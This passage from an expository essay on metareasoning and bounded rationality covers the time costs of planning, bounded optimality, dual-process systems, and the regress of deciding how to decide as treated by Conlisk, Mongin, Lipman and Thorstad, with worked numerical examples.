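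Here t<sub>m</sub> is the time spent planning the solution, t<sub>e</sub> is the time spent carrying it out, and t<sub>mm</sub> is the time spent deciding how to divide time between the two.

In a simple version of one of their models, a perfect answer is worth 1, and the agent's answer is worth 1 − 1/(K t<sub>e</sub>), where K is the speed at which it works. Planning raises the speed from an initial k<sub>0</sub> by an amount l per second, and every second of delay costs c. At the optimum, the agent plans until its speed reaches

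K = (l<sup>2</sup>/c)<sup>1/3</sup>

and then works on the solution for K/l seconds. If its speed is already higher than this, it shouldn't plan at all.

Suppose k<sub>0</sub> and l are both 1 and each second of delay reduces the answer's value by 1/64. The agent should plan for three seconds, which raises its speed from 1 to 4, and then work for four. Its answer is worth 0.94 before subtracting 0.11 for the delay, which leaves 0.83. Without planning, the best it can do is work for eight seconds, which leaves 0.75. Five seconds of delay would cancel this gain of about 0.08, so working out how to split its time is worthwhile only if it takes less than five seconds. If delay reduces the value eight times as fast, the agent should plan for one second and work for two, and working out the split is worthwhile only if it takes less than about two thirds of a second.

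Horvitz and Breese's solution was to do the mathematics beforehand, so that the agent only has to put a few numbers into a formula, which takes a small, constant time. They set this time at 0.01 seconds in an example where the agent can't plan and only decides when to stop. With a delay penalty of 0.04 per second, the best working time was 9.16 seconds and the net value was 0.23. When they doubled the penalty, the best working time fell to 2.23 seconds and the net value to 0.02. At that higher penalty, spending even 0.3 seconds on finding the stopping time would have used up the entire value.

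The formula requires the agent to know how much a second of planning will speed up its work. Breese and Horvitz addressed this problem in *Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks*, which they wrote in 1990 and which went online in 2013. Belief networks are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another, and a program can often calculate with them faster after rearranging them. Their program monitored its own progress and decided whether to look for a better arrangement or use the best one so far. They found that the benefit of optimizing the division of time between rearranging and calculating depended heavily on how quickly an answer lost value with delay.

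### Judging whole programs

Metareasoning can take little computation if the agent uses a formula like Horvitz and Breese's, but such a formula works well only on problems that fit its model. Another approach is to learn a policy offline, as Callaway and colleagues did, so that most of the computation happens before the agent has any real decisions to make.

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, changed what the theory optimizes. They observed that an agent that looks for the best sequence of computations for each decision may face a metalevel problem harder than the object-level one, and that its metalevel computations take time too. Their alternative was *bounded optimality*, which means being the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment. If V(l, M, E) is the average payoff of running program l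 on machine M in the environments E, the bounded-optimal program is

l<sub>opt</sub> = argmax<sub>l</sub> V(l, M, E),

where l ranges over all the programs that M can run, and argmax picks out the one with the highest payoff.

V already accounts for the time a program spends on metareasoning, because the program runs in real time. A program that estimates the value of its computations is therefore better than one that doesn't only if it gets better results overall. Some program must also be the best by this measure. No program on an ordinary computer can play perfect chess under a tournament clock, but among all the programs that fit into eight megabytes of memory, at least one has the best expected results.

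Russell and Subramanian's example was a machine that sorts mail. It reads the postal code on each letter and has to send the letter to a bin or reject it before the next one arrives, but it can't predict exactly when that will be. It can run several recognition networks one after another, and the slower networks are more accurate. When the next letter arrives, the machine uses the result of the best network that has finished.

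Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time within ten seconds. A quick network takes one second and is right half the time, and a slow one takes six seconds and is right 90% of the time. The machine sorts 45% of letters correctly with only the quick network and 36% with only the slow one. If it runs the quick one and then the slow one, it can use the quick answer when the slow network doesn't finish, and it sorts 57% correctly. Russell and Subramanian proved that when the arrival time is known, the machine needs only one network, the most accurate one that can finish in time.

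A simulated sorter had 40 networks to choose from, which took between 1 and 40 seconds to run. The best sequence of networks and the best single network both peaked at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence did about 7% better on a measure that combined accuracy, speed and the share of letters rejected. The improvement required no additional computing power, and it grew as arrival times became less predictable.

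The designer of the mail sorter still has to find the best sequence of networks before the machine is switched on. Russell and Subramanian showed that the networks should run in order of increasing accuracy, but with 40 networks that still leaves about a trillion possible sequences. Their method finds the best one in roughly 1.3 million steps. This computation hardly matters because the machine runs for so long. At six letters a minute, it handles 8,640 letters a day, so the search averages about 150 steps per letter after one day and less than half a step after a year.

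The search took so little computation only because the designer considered a narrow class of programs. The number of different programs that fit in eight megabytes of memory has about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian acknowledged that strict bounded optimality would probably be difficult to achieve with a larger class. The designer also has to know how accurate each network is. Russell and Subramanian showed that a learning algorithm can estimate this from examples, and that small errors have a limited effect. If each learned network is within one percentage point of the best possible and each estimate of accuracy is off by at most one point, the resulting sequence is very likely to be within three points of the optimum.

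A faster machine can replace part of the search. Russell and Subramanian described a program that needs no information about when interruptions are likely. It runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, then four, and so on, and keeps the best result so far. When they simulated it on a machine four times as fast, it was more accurate than sequences designed for each pattern of arrivals, at every arrival rate they tried. With this approach, the designer would pay for hardware instead of searching again each time the pattern changed.

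In both cases, the learning and the search happen outside the agent. Russell and Subramanian noted that an agent that learns for itself might have no stable best design, and would have to keep rewriting itself as its program became obsolete. The agent would then again have to spend its own computation on the design search.

Automated machine learning tools search for a good learning algorithm and good settings for a particular dataset. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) describes this search as metalevel deliberation. Testing a candidate means training it on the data, so every search takes computing time, and users normally set a limit. One tool, auto-sklearn, begins with candidates that did well on earlier datasets, so the computation spent on those datasets helps many later searches. Another, ML-Plan, decides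 when to stop looking for new candidates and spend the remaining time re-examining the best ones. Hüllermeier and colleagues had the impression that existing tools do not make such decisions in a provably optimal way.

### Why a few ways of thinking may be enough

An agent can also reduce its metareasoning by giving itself fewer options. Many psychologists hold that people have a quick and a slow system of thinking, much like those in Knight's early account. Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, asked how many systems a bounded-optimal agent should have if each one does a different amount of computation. More systems let the agent match its effort to the problem more closely, but make it harder to choose between them.

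Suppose an agent meets four kinds of problem equally often, which take 1, 2, 3 and 10 seconds of thought to solve. Each of its systems thinks for a fixed time, and the agent uses the fastest one that can solve the problem. With one system, it has to think for 10 seconds every time. With two, the best pair thinks for 3 and 10 seconds, and the average falls to 4.75 seconds. Suppose also that each system after the first adds a fixed amount to the time the agent needs to choose between them.

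| Systems | Average thinking time | Total if each extra system adds 0.2 s | Total if it adds 1 s | Total if it adds 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | **10** | **10** |
| 2 | 4.75 | 4.95 | **5.75** | 10.75 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 4.65 | 6.25 | 16.25 |
| 4 | 4 | **4.6** | 7 | 22 |

The second system saves more than five seconds, while the third and fourth save half a second or less. Two systems are therefore best when choosing between them takes a moderate amount of time. All four are worth having if choosing takes very little time, and only one if it takes a lot. If every problem took 10 seconds, the agent would need only one system, however quick the choice.

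Milli and colleagues studied a single choice between two alternatives and planning in a Markov decision process. In both tasks, the best number of systems depended on how much the environment varied and how costly metareasoning was. When the best number was two, one system was fast and error-prone and the other slow and accurate, as the psychological theories describe. In a later paper, *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories* (2021), they found a plausible range of conditions in which the best pair is one system that does not deliberate and another that deliberates to be more accurate.

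These results show what would be optimal in a model, but they do not establish that human thinking developed for this reason. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, explained the two systems differently. In their account, an agent adapts better if it keeps the description of its own behaviour short, and this produces one simple process and one complex one. They applied a single model to findings on self-control, learning from rewards and judgement. Having two systems therefore does not by itself show that a mind is saving computation on choosing between them.

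## Whether the regress of higher-order decisions ends

Milli and colleagues' agent saves time by having only a few ways of thinking, but it needs a method of choosing between them, and it could spend time looking for a good method too. Conlisk wrote this regress as a sequence of problems. Let P be the object-level problem, stated as though thinking used no resources, and let F be the operation of adding to a problem the resources used in solving it. F(P) is the problem of making the decision while taking into account the thought that goes into it. Solving F(P) takes further thought, which F(P) does not count. Counting it gives F<sup>2</sup>(P), but this leaves out the thought needed to solve F<sup>2</sup>(P) itself, so the sequence never ends.

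In 1954, before he wrote about the digit of pi, Savage considered treating calculation as an act that a person must decide on, but suspected that this would lead to "fruitless and endless regression". Conlisk collected similar remarks and found that hardly anyone had pursued the problem further.

### Stopping at F(P)

In Conlisk's example, P is the problem of choosing a decision X to make a payoff Π(X) as large as possible. The best decision is X\*. The agent also has a rule of thumb that gives it a decision X<sub>0</sub> for free. If it puts in an amount of effort T, at a cost of C per unit, it reaches a decision X(T), which on average gets closer to X\* as T increases. X(T) also has a random part, since an agent that could predict exactly where its thinking would lead would already have the answer. F(P) is the problem of choosing the T that maximizes

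E[Π(X(T))] − CT.

For example, suppose a shop would earn $100 at the best price but loses an average of $64 of that at its usual price. Each hour of analysis costs $5 and cuts the expected loss to a quarter of what it was.

| Hours of analysis | Expected profit | Profit after paying for the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $36 | $36 |
| 1 | $84 | $79 |
| 2 | $96 | $86 |
| 3 | $99 | $84 |

The shop should stop after two hours. It still expects to lose $4 by setting a slightly wrong price, so solving F(P) doesn't make it perfectly rational about P. But the shop needs the table to know that two hours is best. If making the table takes an hour, the shop ends up with $81, less than the $84 it would get by always analysing for three hours without a table. Whether to make the table is part of F<sup>2</sup>(P).

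Conlisk sorted economic models by which problem they contain and by how the agent deals with it. He called these the ways to "close" a model.

| Problem | The agent optimizes | The agent adapts or follows a rule |
|---|---|---|
| P | It finds the best decision, as in most of economics | It uses a rule of thumb, as in most models of bounded rationality |
| F(P) | It spends the best amount of effort on the decision | It sets its effort by a rule, for example by adjusting it after each decision |

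Only a few models contain F(P), and most of these let the agent find the best amount of effort, as Baumol and Quandt proposed. Conlisk objected that F(P) is often more complicated than P, so it is unclear why an agent that can't solve P would be able to solve F(P). The agent might learn from experience how much to think, but only if it meets a series of problems that all stay hard enough for the cost of thinking to matter, the same amount of effort is best for each of them, and the agent finds that amount. Conlisk considered these conditions delicate. He was still willing to use the best solution to F(P) as a convenient compromise, because it at least takes the cost of thinking into account.

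Conlisk thought model builders could sensibly ask what the best decision is and how much effort an agent should spend approximating it, but he advised them to stop there. He found F<sup>2</sup>(P) "overly convoluted" and the later problems even more so. He did not claim that the regress converges, and he saw no reason to think that it often does or that its limit would describe a problem anybody has. Escaping the regress seemed to him to require some principle other than optimization, such as learning or adaptation.

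### When a regress is harmless

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued against the view that an action is intelligent only because the person planned it intelligently beforehand. Planning can also be intelligent or stupid, so by the same view an intelligent plan must come from intelligent planning of the plan, which must come from still earlier planning, and so on. Ryle thought that an infinite regress was enough to refute a theory, and he concluded that the view was absurd. *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (Mongin 2000) discusses his argument.

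Mongin replied that Ryle's argument would refute too much. Every existing theory of rational choice traces a choice back to some process that produced it, so the argument would count against satisficing as much as against optimization. An infinite regress is also not always a defect. Game theorists often assume that the rules of a game are *common knowledge*, meaning that every player knows them, every player knows that every player knows them, and so on forever. No finite number of these steps is enough, but players can reach common knowledge by hearing someone read the rules aloud to all of them together. Game theorists also have equivalent definitions of common knowledge that don't mention infinity.

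For Mongin, the question is therefore whether the sequence of decisions converges. The most natural test is *stationarity*: the recommended decision stays the same from some level on. The regress is harmless if it has such a level, called a fixed point, and vicious otherwise. Whether it has one can depend on the costs in the particular case, so a regress argument cannot rule out a whole class of theories at once.

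### The firm that pays its programmers

Mongin's example is a firm that uses only labour and chooses how much to produce. Let e be the wage, and let U(e, d) be the firm's profit if it produces d at that wage. A rule r<sub>1</sub> specifies an output for each wage. Ignoring the cost of calculation, the best rule r<sub>1</sub>\* gives the output with the highest profit at every wage. But the firm employs programmers to work out its output, and it pays them the wage e as well. If C<sub>1</sub>(e, r<sub>1</sub>) is the cost of using a rule, the firm should choose, at each wage, the rule that maximizes

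U(e, r<sub>1</sub>(e)) − C<sub>1</sub>(e, r<sub>1</sub>).

The solution is a second-level rule r<sub>2</sub>\*, which specifies a first-level rule for each wage. Using r<sub>2</sub>\* also has a cost, which appears only in the third-level problem. In general, each problem includes the cost of using the rule one level below, but not the cost of using the rule that solves it.

Mongin then assumed that, other things being equal, a rule with more distinct decisions costs more to use. From this he proved that the regress does not converge at any wage unless r<sub>1</sub>\* is constant, meaning that it gives the same output at every wage.

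Suppose the wage can be low or high. At the low wage, the firm makes $1,000 by producing 100 units and $900 by producing 60. At the high wage, it makes $300 with 100 units and $500 with 60. So r<sub>1</sub>\* is "produce 100 if the wage is low and 60 if it is high". Suppose also that a rule with two different outputs costs $40 to use, and a rule that always gives the same output costs $10. At the low wage, r<sub>1</sub>\* leaves the firm with $960, but "always produce 100" would leave it with $990. At the high wage, r<sub>1</sub>\* leaves it with $460, but "always produce 60" would leave it with $490. At either wage, the firm does better by dropping r<sub>1</sub>\* for a constant rule.

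The new solution r<sub>2</sub>\* is therefore "use 'always 100' if the wage is low and 'always 60' if it is high". This solution contains two different rules, so it costs more to use than a second-level rule that picks the same first-level rule at every wage. At the third level, the firm drops r<sub>2</sub>\* for the same reason it dropped r<sub>1</sub>\*, and this repeats at every later level. If 100 units had been best at both wages, r<sub>1</sub>\* would have been constant, and no rule with fewer decisions could have replaced it.

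In this example, the cost of responding to the wage never goes away. The rule "always produce 100" costs the firm little to use, but the firm can only pick it sensibly if it knows that the wage is low and that 100 units is best at a low wage. The second-level problem includes the cost of using the rule but not the cost of picking it. The third-level problem includes the cost of picking it, but that cost can only be avoided by moving it up another level.

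At every level, however, the firm produces 100 units at the low wage and 60 at the high wage, and only the rule that leads to this output changes. Mongin's proof compares rules, but someone who cares only about output could say that the regress in this example has converged from the start.

Counting the cost of calculation can change the output too. Suppose the firm could repeat last year's output of 95 units without any programming, for a profit of $995 at the low wage. That is less than it would earn from 100 units if programming were free, but more than the $990 left after paying for a constant rule. So r<sub>1</sub>\* can recommend the wrong output once the firm counts the cost of programming. But this changes the output only once, and the assumption that rules with more decisions cost more doesn't imply that it will keep changing.

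Mongin mentioned two other limitations. First, the wage affects costs at every level of the model, because the firm uses the same programmers throughout or pays different kinds of programmer in fixed proportion. Without this, the regress would "completely change in character". Second, the model covers only changes of decision within optimization. An optimizer might also find that a different method, such as satisficing, is worth more after costs, and that method might then give way to another. Mongin considered this regress much harder to analyse. He offered his result as an argument, not an impossibility theorem, and thought it worked only if the burden of proof falls on those who hold that optimizing is always rational.

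### Three defences of optimization

Mongin answered three objections that economists and philosophers had raised in discussions with him. One was that the regress has no bearing on whether a principle of decision is a good one. He replied that a principle should be *reflectively coherent*, meaning that it should recommend the same thing whether or not it takes into account how the agent applies it. He compared a principle that fails this test to imposing tolerance by killing the intolerant. He granted that reflective coherence may not matter to an economist who only wants to predict behaviour, but he was asking whether optimizing is rational, and a principle that undermines itself when applied is a poor guide to action.

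Others objected that people reason at only a few levels and can't say what resources further levels would use. Mongin answered that infinitely many steps can fit into a finite time if they get shorter quickly enough, as in the mathematical solution to Zeno's paradoxes of motion. This is his weakest reply, because Conitzer and Sandholm's results suggest that deciding how to compute can be harder than the computing itself, so the steps may not get shorter.

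He had a better reply to economists who say that people optimize up to some level and no further. If the economists mean that people really stop there, people don't optimize with respect to all their costs, and the theory is not a theory of optimization. If they mean that people optimize at higher levels without being aware of it, the economists have to assume that costs exist at those levels, and the regress becomes a problem for their theory.

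The last objection was that the regress affects every principle of decision equally. Mongin replied that calling optimization as unjustified as its rivals is hardly a defence of it. He also denied that the rivals are equally affected. A firm could optimize up to some level n and, at each higher level, keep the rule from the level below, which makes the sequence stationary by construction. Conlisk's advice to stop at F(P) is a routine of this kind.

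Such a routine converges wherever it stops, even at a bad stopping point. A shop that never analyses its prices has no regress, but it earns $36 when it could earn $86. Mongin acknowledged that these routines may be grossly inefficient, but regarded efficiency as separate from convergence. Reflective coherence therefore doesn't determine where an agent should stop, because many stopping points satisfy it and some are much better than others.

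### Lipman's fixed point

Lipman reached a more favourable conclusion by changing what goes into the sequence. In his example of the 500-digit number, he represented the agent's uncertainty by letting it assign a probability to logically impossible states of the world, such as one in which a composite number is prime. By computing, the agent learns that some of these states are impossible and rules them out.

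Besides choosing one of the two payoffs, the agent can try to test the number. But it may not know how long the test will take, or whether its calculator can handle 500 digits. It could reduce this uncertainty by buying a book of algorithms or learning a programming language, but it may also be unsure how useful those would be. Each option for reducing uncertainty brings new uncertainty, which the agent could then try to reduce in turn.

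Lipman defined an operator for one round of this process. It takes a set of options and adds every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about them. Let D<sub>0</sub> be the original actions, D<sub>1</sub> the set after one round, D<sub>2</sub> the set after two, and so on. A fixed point is a set that the operator leaves unchanged because it already contains every way the agent has of resolving its uncertainty about the options in it. For Lipman, the real question about the regress was whether such a set exists.

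He needed a limit on how much one computation can reveal. If every possible question about the states counted as a computation, there would always be more computations than states, and the states could never describe the agent's uncertainty about all of them. The limit can be very large, even infinite.

### Why an infinite sequence may be too short

The obvious candidate for a fixed point is D<sub>ω</sub>, the set of all options that appear at some finite level, where ω stands for the first number after all the counting numbers. Because each option first appears at a finite level, the model already describes the agent's uncertainty about it.

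But D<sub>ω</sub> leaves out some options. The agent could run a computation about its original problem, then one about an uncertainty that appears only at level 1, then one about an uncertainty that appears only at level 2, and so on forever. This procedure uses every level, so it does not belong to any finite one. A second example takes only two steps: the agent runs a computation with infinitely many possible results, and each result sends it to a different level for its next computation. Both procedures become available only at the limit, so D<sub>ω</sub> is not a fixed point.

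Lipman's solution was to continue past ω, to levels ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, through the *transfinite ordinals*. At some levels, the model again collects everything from the levels below. The procedures that caused the trouble use higher and higher levels, with no highest one. A procedure can do this only if it has enough branches, one for each possible history of results. Since every history is finite, the number of branches has an upper limit. For any such limit, there is an ordinal so high that no sequence of lower levels with that many steps climbs all the way to it. At that level, every procedure the agent could form already belongs to some lower level, so adding another round changes nothing and the regress has a fixed point.

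For example, suppose each computation ends in "yes" or "no". A procedure that stops within 20 steps has at most about two million histories. If every procedure must stop after some number of steps, and each computation uses only a finite number of levels, then every procedure belongs to a finite level and D<sub>ω</sub> is a fixed point. A computer with a deadline fits this case. If a procedure may run forever, it can have as many histories as there are counting numbers, and the fixed point may lie far beyond ω. Lipman did not want to impose a deadline on every agent, because there is often time for one more computation.

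### What the fixed point establishes

The person building the model constructs these levels, and the agent does not reason through them. The levels describe all the agent's options, including every way of improving its view of them. Lipman argued that once this description is complete, the only reasonable assumption is that the agent chooses the option that looks best to it. Economists can then assume, without contradicting themselves, that an agent of limited rationality uses the "optimal" decision procedure. This answers Conlisk's question about why an agent that fails at P should succeed at F(P), but it does so by defining "optimal" as best in the agent's own view.

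Someone choosing between $100 and the payoff on the 500-digit number might think there is a 70% chance that the number is prime, and that testing it would take weeks. The uncertain payoff is then worth $60 to him, so he takes the $100. An ordinary computer can test such a number in less than a second, and if he knew the answer he would get $130 on average, $30 more than he does now. In Lipman's model he has still chosen optimally, because he thought the test would take too long to be worthwhile.

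Lipman acknowledged that his model takes the agent's first, unconsidered impressions as given, though they may be badly mistaken, and does not explain how the facts of a problem produce them. The proof also shows that a suitable set of options exists but not how to construct it, and no procedure in the set can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that procedure itself. An economist can therefore use optimization to describe a bounded agent, but the model does not help the agent decide how long to think.

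### Stopping at a finite level

Philosophers have asked more directly about stopping. Holly Smith's 1991 paper on deciding how to decide is subtitled "Is There a Regress Problem?". Hanti Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014), observed that in daily life people stop moving to higher-order decisions at some finite point. He took the problem to be explaining what would make stopping rational. Lipman's transfinite fixed point doesn't explain this, since nobody reaches it by thinking.

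Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, uses the example of deciding how much to save for retirement. The saver could also decide how to think about saving, how to choose a way of thinking about it, and so on. Thorstad says a solution to this regress should specify which of these problems the saver has, show that there is usually something rational to do about it, and describe a problem that a bounded agent could plausibly face.

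On one common approach, which Thorstad calls *the way of indirection*, an action is rational if it results from a rational way of deciding, and that way of deciding is rational if it results from rational thinking at the next level up. Thorstad places Simon's procedural rationality in this tradition, and he treats Lipman's and Mongin's results as attempts to extend it to the whole regress. He doubts that bounded agents face the problems in such models, because the effort of solving each higher problem rises quickly while the benefit soon diminishes.

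His main objection is that, on this approach, every level must get the same verdict. He illustrates it with a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, though it costs 5. Experiments have found that people take longer and feel less sure on puzzles of this kind than on similar ones without the trap, so they seem to monitor their own thinking quite well. Checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so even a sensible policy about when to check lets some errors through. Thorstad wants to say that someone who answers 10 cents under such a policy managed his thinking rationally but reasoned badly and reached an irrational belief. On the way of indirection, the answer has to count as rational because it came from a rational policy.

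Another approach weakens the standard, so that an action is rational if it is good enough. According to Thorstad, the philosopher Jon Elster proposed in 1983 that the agent end the regress by deciding at some level to stop deliberating and act, and by choosing through satisficing. Thorstad agrees that people should stop somewhere, but says that a solution has to justify this. Acting without further thought doesn't guarantee a good enough result. A satisficer also has to decide what aspiration level to set, when to change it, and in what order to look at options, and it can deliberate about each of these decisions.

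### Judging each level separately

Thorstad's own proposal, *the way of level separation*, applies a maximizing standard to each level directly. An action is rational if no other available action has a higher expected value. A way of deciding is rational if no other way of deciding has a higher expected value, taking into account the time and effort spent thinking. In the pricing example, the shop should analyse for two hours, so its deliberation is rational. The price it chooses may still be irrational, because a better price was available.

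Thorstad adds that theorists should pay at least as much attention to how people decide as to what they choose. His example is a mother who borrows too much because she is busy working out how to pay for food and electricity. She has allocated her attention as well as she can, but the loan is still a mistake. People who judge only the loan or only her deliberation could overlook how well she allocated her attention or excuse the mistake.

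Thorstad holds that an agent faces a separate problem at each level where it has options. People may face only the first few levels, because they can't respond to considerations further up. If an agent does have options at higher levels, the rational choice there may be to do nothing. Thinking at the twelfth level, for example, would probably take too much effort and be too unreliable to be worthwhile. Each problem can have its own solution, so nobody has to find one that settles them all. People don't need an elaborate theory of their own minds to deal with the lower levels. On a view that Thorstad describes as increasingly popular, they often choose how to think by responding to feelings that arise as they think, such as a sense that something is wrong.

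This answers Lin's question. It is rational to stop at a level when the drawbacks of thinking at the next one would outweigh the benefits, even if the agent never works this out. The answer works because Thorstad is stating a standard for judging agents, not a procedure for them to follow, and he accepts that calculating the best action is often a poor way to choose one. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality is similar, since a program can be the best for its machine without containing a proof that it is.

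The disadvantage of Thorstad's account is that an agent following a bad routine may be unable to tell that it is bad. A shop that never analyses its prices and a shop that always analyses them for two hours both stop without deliberating about whether to continue. Level separation implies that only the second shop deliberates rationally, but the first would have to do some analysis to find out that it should do more. The account therefore removes the paradox but does not solve the practical problem of finding a good place to stop.

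Mongin would probably object that a standard that leaves out how the agent applies it is what he called reflectively incoherent. Thorstad can reply that verdicts can differ between levels without being inconsistent, because they concern different choices. In the firm example, "100 units is the best output at the low wage" and "a rule that follows the wage is not worth $40" are both true. This reply is convincing about separate judgements, but it does not provide the single, fully optimal plan that Mongin was looking for.

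### Replacing metareasoning with a limit on information

Computer scientists have also tried to avoid the regress. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, start with an agent that has to choose a policy π with utility U(π). Metareasoning changes the agent's objective to U(π) − C(π), where C(π) is the cost of evaluating the policy. But the agent still has to maximize the new objective perfectly, which they say is typically harder, and it has not counted the cost of doing that. They conclude that an agent cannot fully account for its own resources for deliberation. It can still use metareasoning, as Russell's programs did, but metareasoning cannot define bounded rationality.

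In their account, the agent tries only to maximize U. Like an anytime algorithm that someone else interrupts, it runs out of resources at a point it can't foresee and has to act on the best policy it has found. An outside observer can describe the result as though the agent had been maximizing U − C, but the agent never considers C.

Ortega and colleagues then measure the cost of a search by information. An agent that draws options at random until it finds an acceptable one needs 1/p draws on average, where p is the share of options that are acceptable. They show that if costs add up over successive stages and rarer targets cost more, the cost must be −(1/α) log p, where α is a positive constant. Halving p therefore doubles the expected number of draws but adds only a fixed amount to the cost.

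This leads to a new objective. Let Q(x) be the probability that the agent would choose option x without deliberating, and P(x) the probability after deliberating. The agent's behaviour maximizes

Σ P(x) U(x) − (1/α) Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

The first part is expected utility. The second is a penalty for how far deliberation has moved the agent from its initial tendencies. When α is close to zero, the penalty for any movement is extremely large and the agent does what it would have done without deliberating. When α is very large, the penalty almost disappears and the agent nearly always picks the best option.

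An agent can behave this way without calculating the formula. It draws an option at random according to Q and accepts it with a probability that depends on the option's utility and on α. If it rejects the option, it draws another. If the highest possible utility is 1 and α is 10, the agent always accepts an option worth 1, accepts one worth 0.9 about 37% of the time, and accepts one worth 0.5 less than 1% of the time. Like satisficing, the method never compares an option with all the others, so it can examine many options at the same time.

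Ortega and colleagues simulated this with a million options whose utilities ran from 0 to 1, with more of them near 0 than near 1. With α at 10, an agent examines about 19 options on average and gets a utility of about 0.89, compared with 0.33 for picking at random. Raising α to 20 roughly doubles the number of options examined, to about 39, but increases utility only to 0.95. The total number of options makes no difference as long as the mix of good and bad ones stays the same.

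If an interruption or a fixed limit of the machine determines α, there is no regress, because the agent never decides how much to think. The theory then describes the behaviour of a limited agent but offers no guidance on its limits. Ortega and colleagues also list as an advantage that the agent can control the difficulty of its search by choosing α. If examining an option lowers the agent's payoff by 0.005, its net payoff is about 0.80 with α at 10 and 0.75 with α at 20, so the value it chooses matters. To choose well, it would need to know how its options are distributed and how much examining each one lowers its payoff, and finding that out also takes effort. An agent that can set α therefore faces Conlisk's F(P) again, with α in place of T.

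## What a second level of optimization gains

An agent that can set α could also look for a better way of setting it, and then for a better way of looking, adding another optimizer each time. The gains usually shrink quickly with each level, so the agent has less reason to keep adding them. They shrink because the upper levels do only a small part of the computation and because a small error near the optimal setting barely reduces performance.

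### A small share of the work

Suppose an agent spends 100 units of computing on a task. Its level-1 optimizer spends 10 units looking for a good way to do the task, and its level-2 optimizer spends 1 unit looking for good settings for the level-1 optimizer.

| Part | Units | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| The task itself | 100 | 90.1% |
| Level 1 | 10 | 9.0% |
| Level 2 | 1 | 0.9% |

The last column also shows the most the agent can save by speeding up that part. If level 2 took 0 units, the total would fall from 111 units to 110, or by 0.9%. A level-3 optimizer that only speeds up level 2 therefore can't save more than 0.9%.

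Engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If one part takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the total time falls by

p(1 − 1/s).

Doubling the speed of level 1 saves 4.5%, and doubling the speed of level 2 saves 0.45%.

If every level takes a tenth as much work as the one below, the agent could add levels forever and the total would never exceed 111.2 units. The levels above the first would together make up 1% of that total. Mongin had this favourable case in mind when he compared the regress to Zeno's paradoxes. The regress then adds very little work, but its upper levels also bring very little benefit.

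The work doesn't always shrink in this way. To evaluate a setting of the level-1 optimizer, a level-2 optimizer normally has to run the level-1 optimizer from start to finish. If each run takes 10 units of work, trying 50 settings takes 500. To be worthwhile, the level-2 optimizer needs either a way to estimate the results with less work or many tasks over which to spread the 500 units.

### Why small errors cost little

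This calculation counts only the work that an optimizer saves. An upper level can also improve the result, for example by helping a shop find a better price.

Suppose the shop from the earlier pricing example sells 20 − p items at a price of p dollars, and the items cost it nothing. Its profit is p(20 − p), which reaches its maximum of $100 at a price of $10.

| Price | Error | Profit | Loss | Gain from halving the error |
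|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 80% | $36.00 | $64.00 | $48.00 |
| $6.00 | 40% | $84.00 | $16.00 | $12.00 |
| $8.00 | 20% | $96.00 | $4.00 | $3.00 |
| $9.00 | 10% | $99.00 | $1.00 | $0.75 |
| $9.50 | 5% | $99.75 | $0.25 | $0.19 |

Errors of 20%, 10% and 5% cost the shop 4%, 1% and 0.25% of its profit, so halving the error always cuts the loss to a quarter. If a first optimizer halves a 20% error, the shop gains $3. A second that halves the remaining error adds 75 cents, and a third adds about 19 cents. If each optimizer costs 50 cents to run, the shop should use only the first two.

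The same thing happens near any smooth peak. Let Π(x) be the payoff of a setting x, x\* the best setting, and d the size of the error. For small errors,

Π(x\* + d) ≈ Π(x\*) + Π′(x\*)d + ½Π″(x\*)d<sup>2</sup>.

The slope Π′ is zero at the peak, so the middle term disappears and the loss grows with the square of the error. The economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen used this result in *Can Small Deviations from Rationality Make Significant Differences to Economic Equilibria?* (1985) to explain why people and firms might keep following slightly wrong rules. Each mistake costs whoever makes it very little, but the combined effect of many such mistakes on the rest of the economy can be much larger.

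An optimizer's performance also has a flat peak as a function of its settings. Suppose a well-run analysis gets the shop's price within 10% of the best price, and an analysis whose own settings are 10% off gets it within 11%. The shop then makes $98.79 instead of $99, so the 10% error in the settings costs it 21 cents, compared with a dollar for a 10% error in the price.

The flatness also supports Conlisk's advice to stop at F(P), the problem of how much to deliberate. In the earlier example, a shop that always analysed its prices for three hours lost only $2 by not working out that two hours was best.

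### Where the derivation fails

Reuse can make a small gain worthwhile, as it did for the firm with the consultant, but it doesn't raise the limit on the saving per task. Suppose a level-2 search takes 500 units and cuts the level-1 search from 10 units to 5 on every later task. After 100 tasks, the agent has recovered the 500 units. After 10,000 tasks, it has saved 49,500 of the 1.1 million units it would have used, or 4.5%, and more tasks could not raise the saving above about 4.55%.

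The gains can also be large when the first optimizer was poor. Suppose the shop's analysts only compare its price with its neighbours' prices, which always leads them to about $6. Paying them for more hours gains nothing, while a better method is worth up to $16 per pricing decision. An upper level may then gain more than the level below it did. From the outside, it is hard to tell whether an optimizer has stopped near the peak or is stuck far from it, because in both cases more effort of the same kind brings no improvement.

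Some payoffs have no flat peak. A traveller who misses a train by one minute loses as much as one who misses it by ten. If the best setting lies right next to a drop like this, a 5% error can lose nearly all of the payoff, and getting the setting exactly right is worth a lot of effort.

### Configurators that tune configurators

Most experiments that use one optimizer to optimize another are from 2016 to 2023, before language models could do much of this work. Several involved *configurators*, programs that try out settings for other programs and keep the best. A configurator has its own settings, which its developers usually choose from experience.

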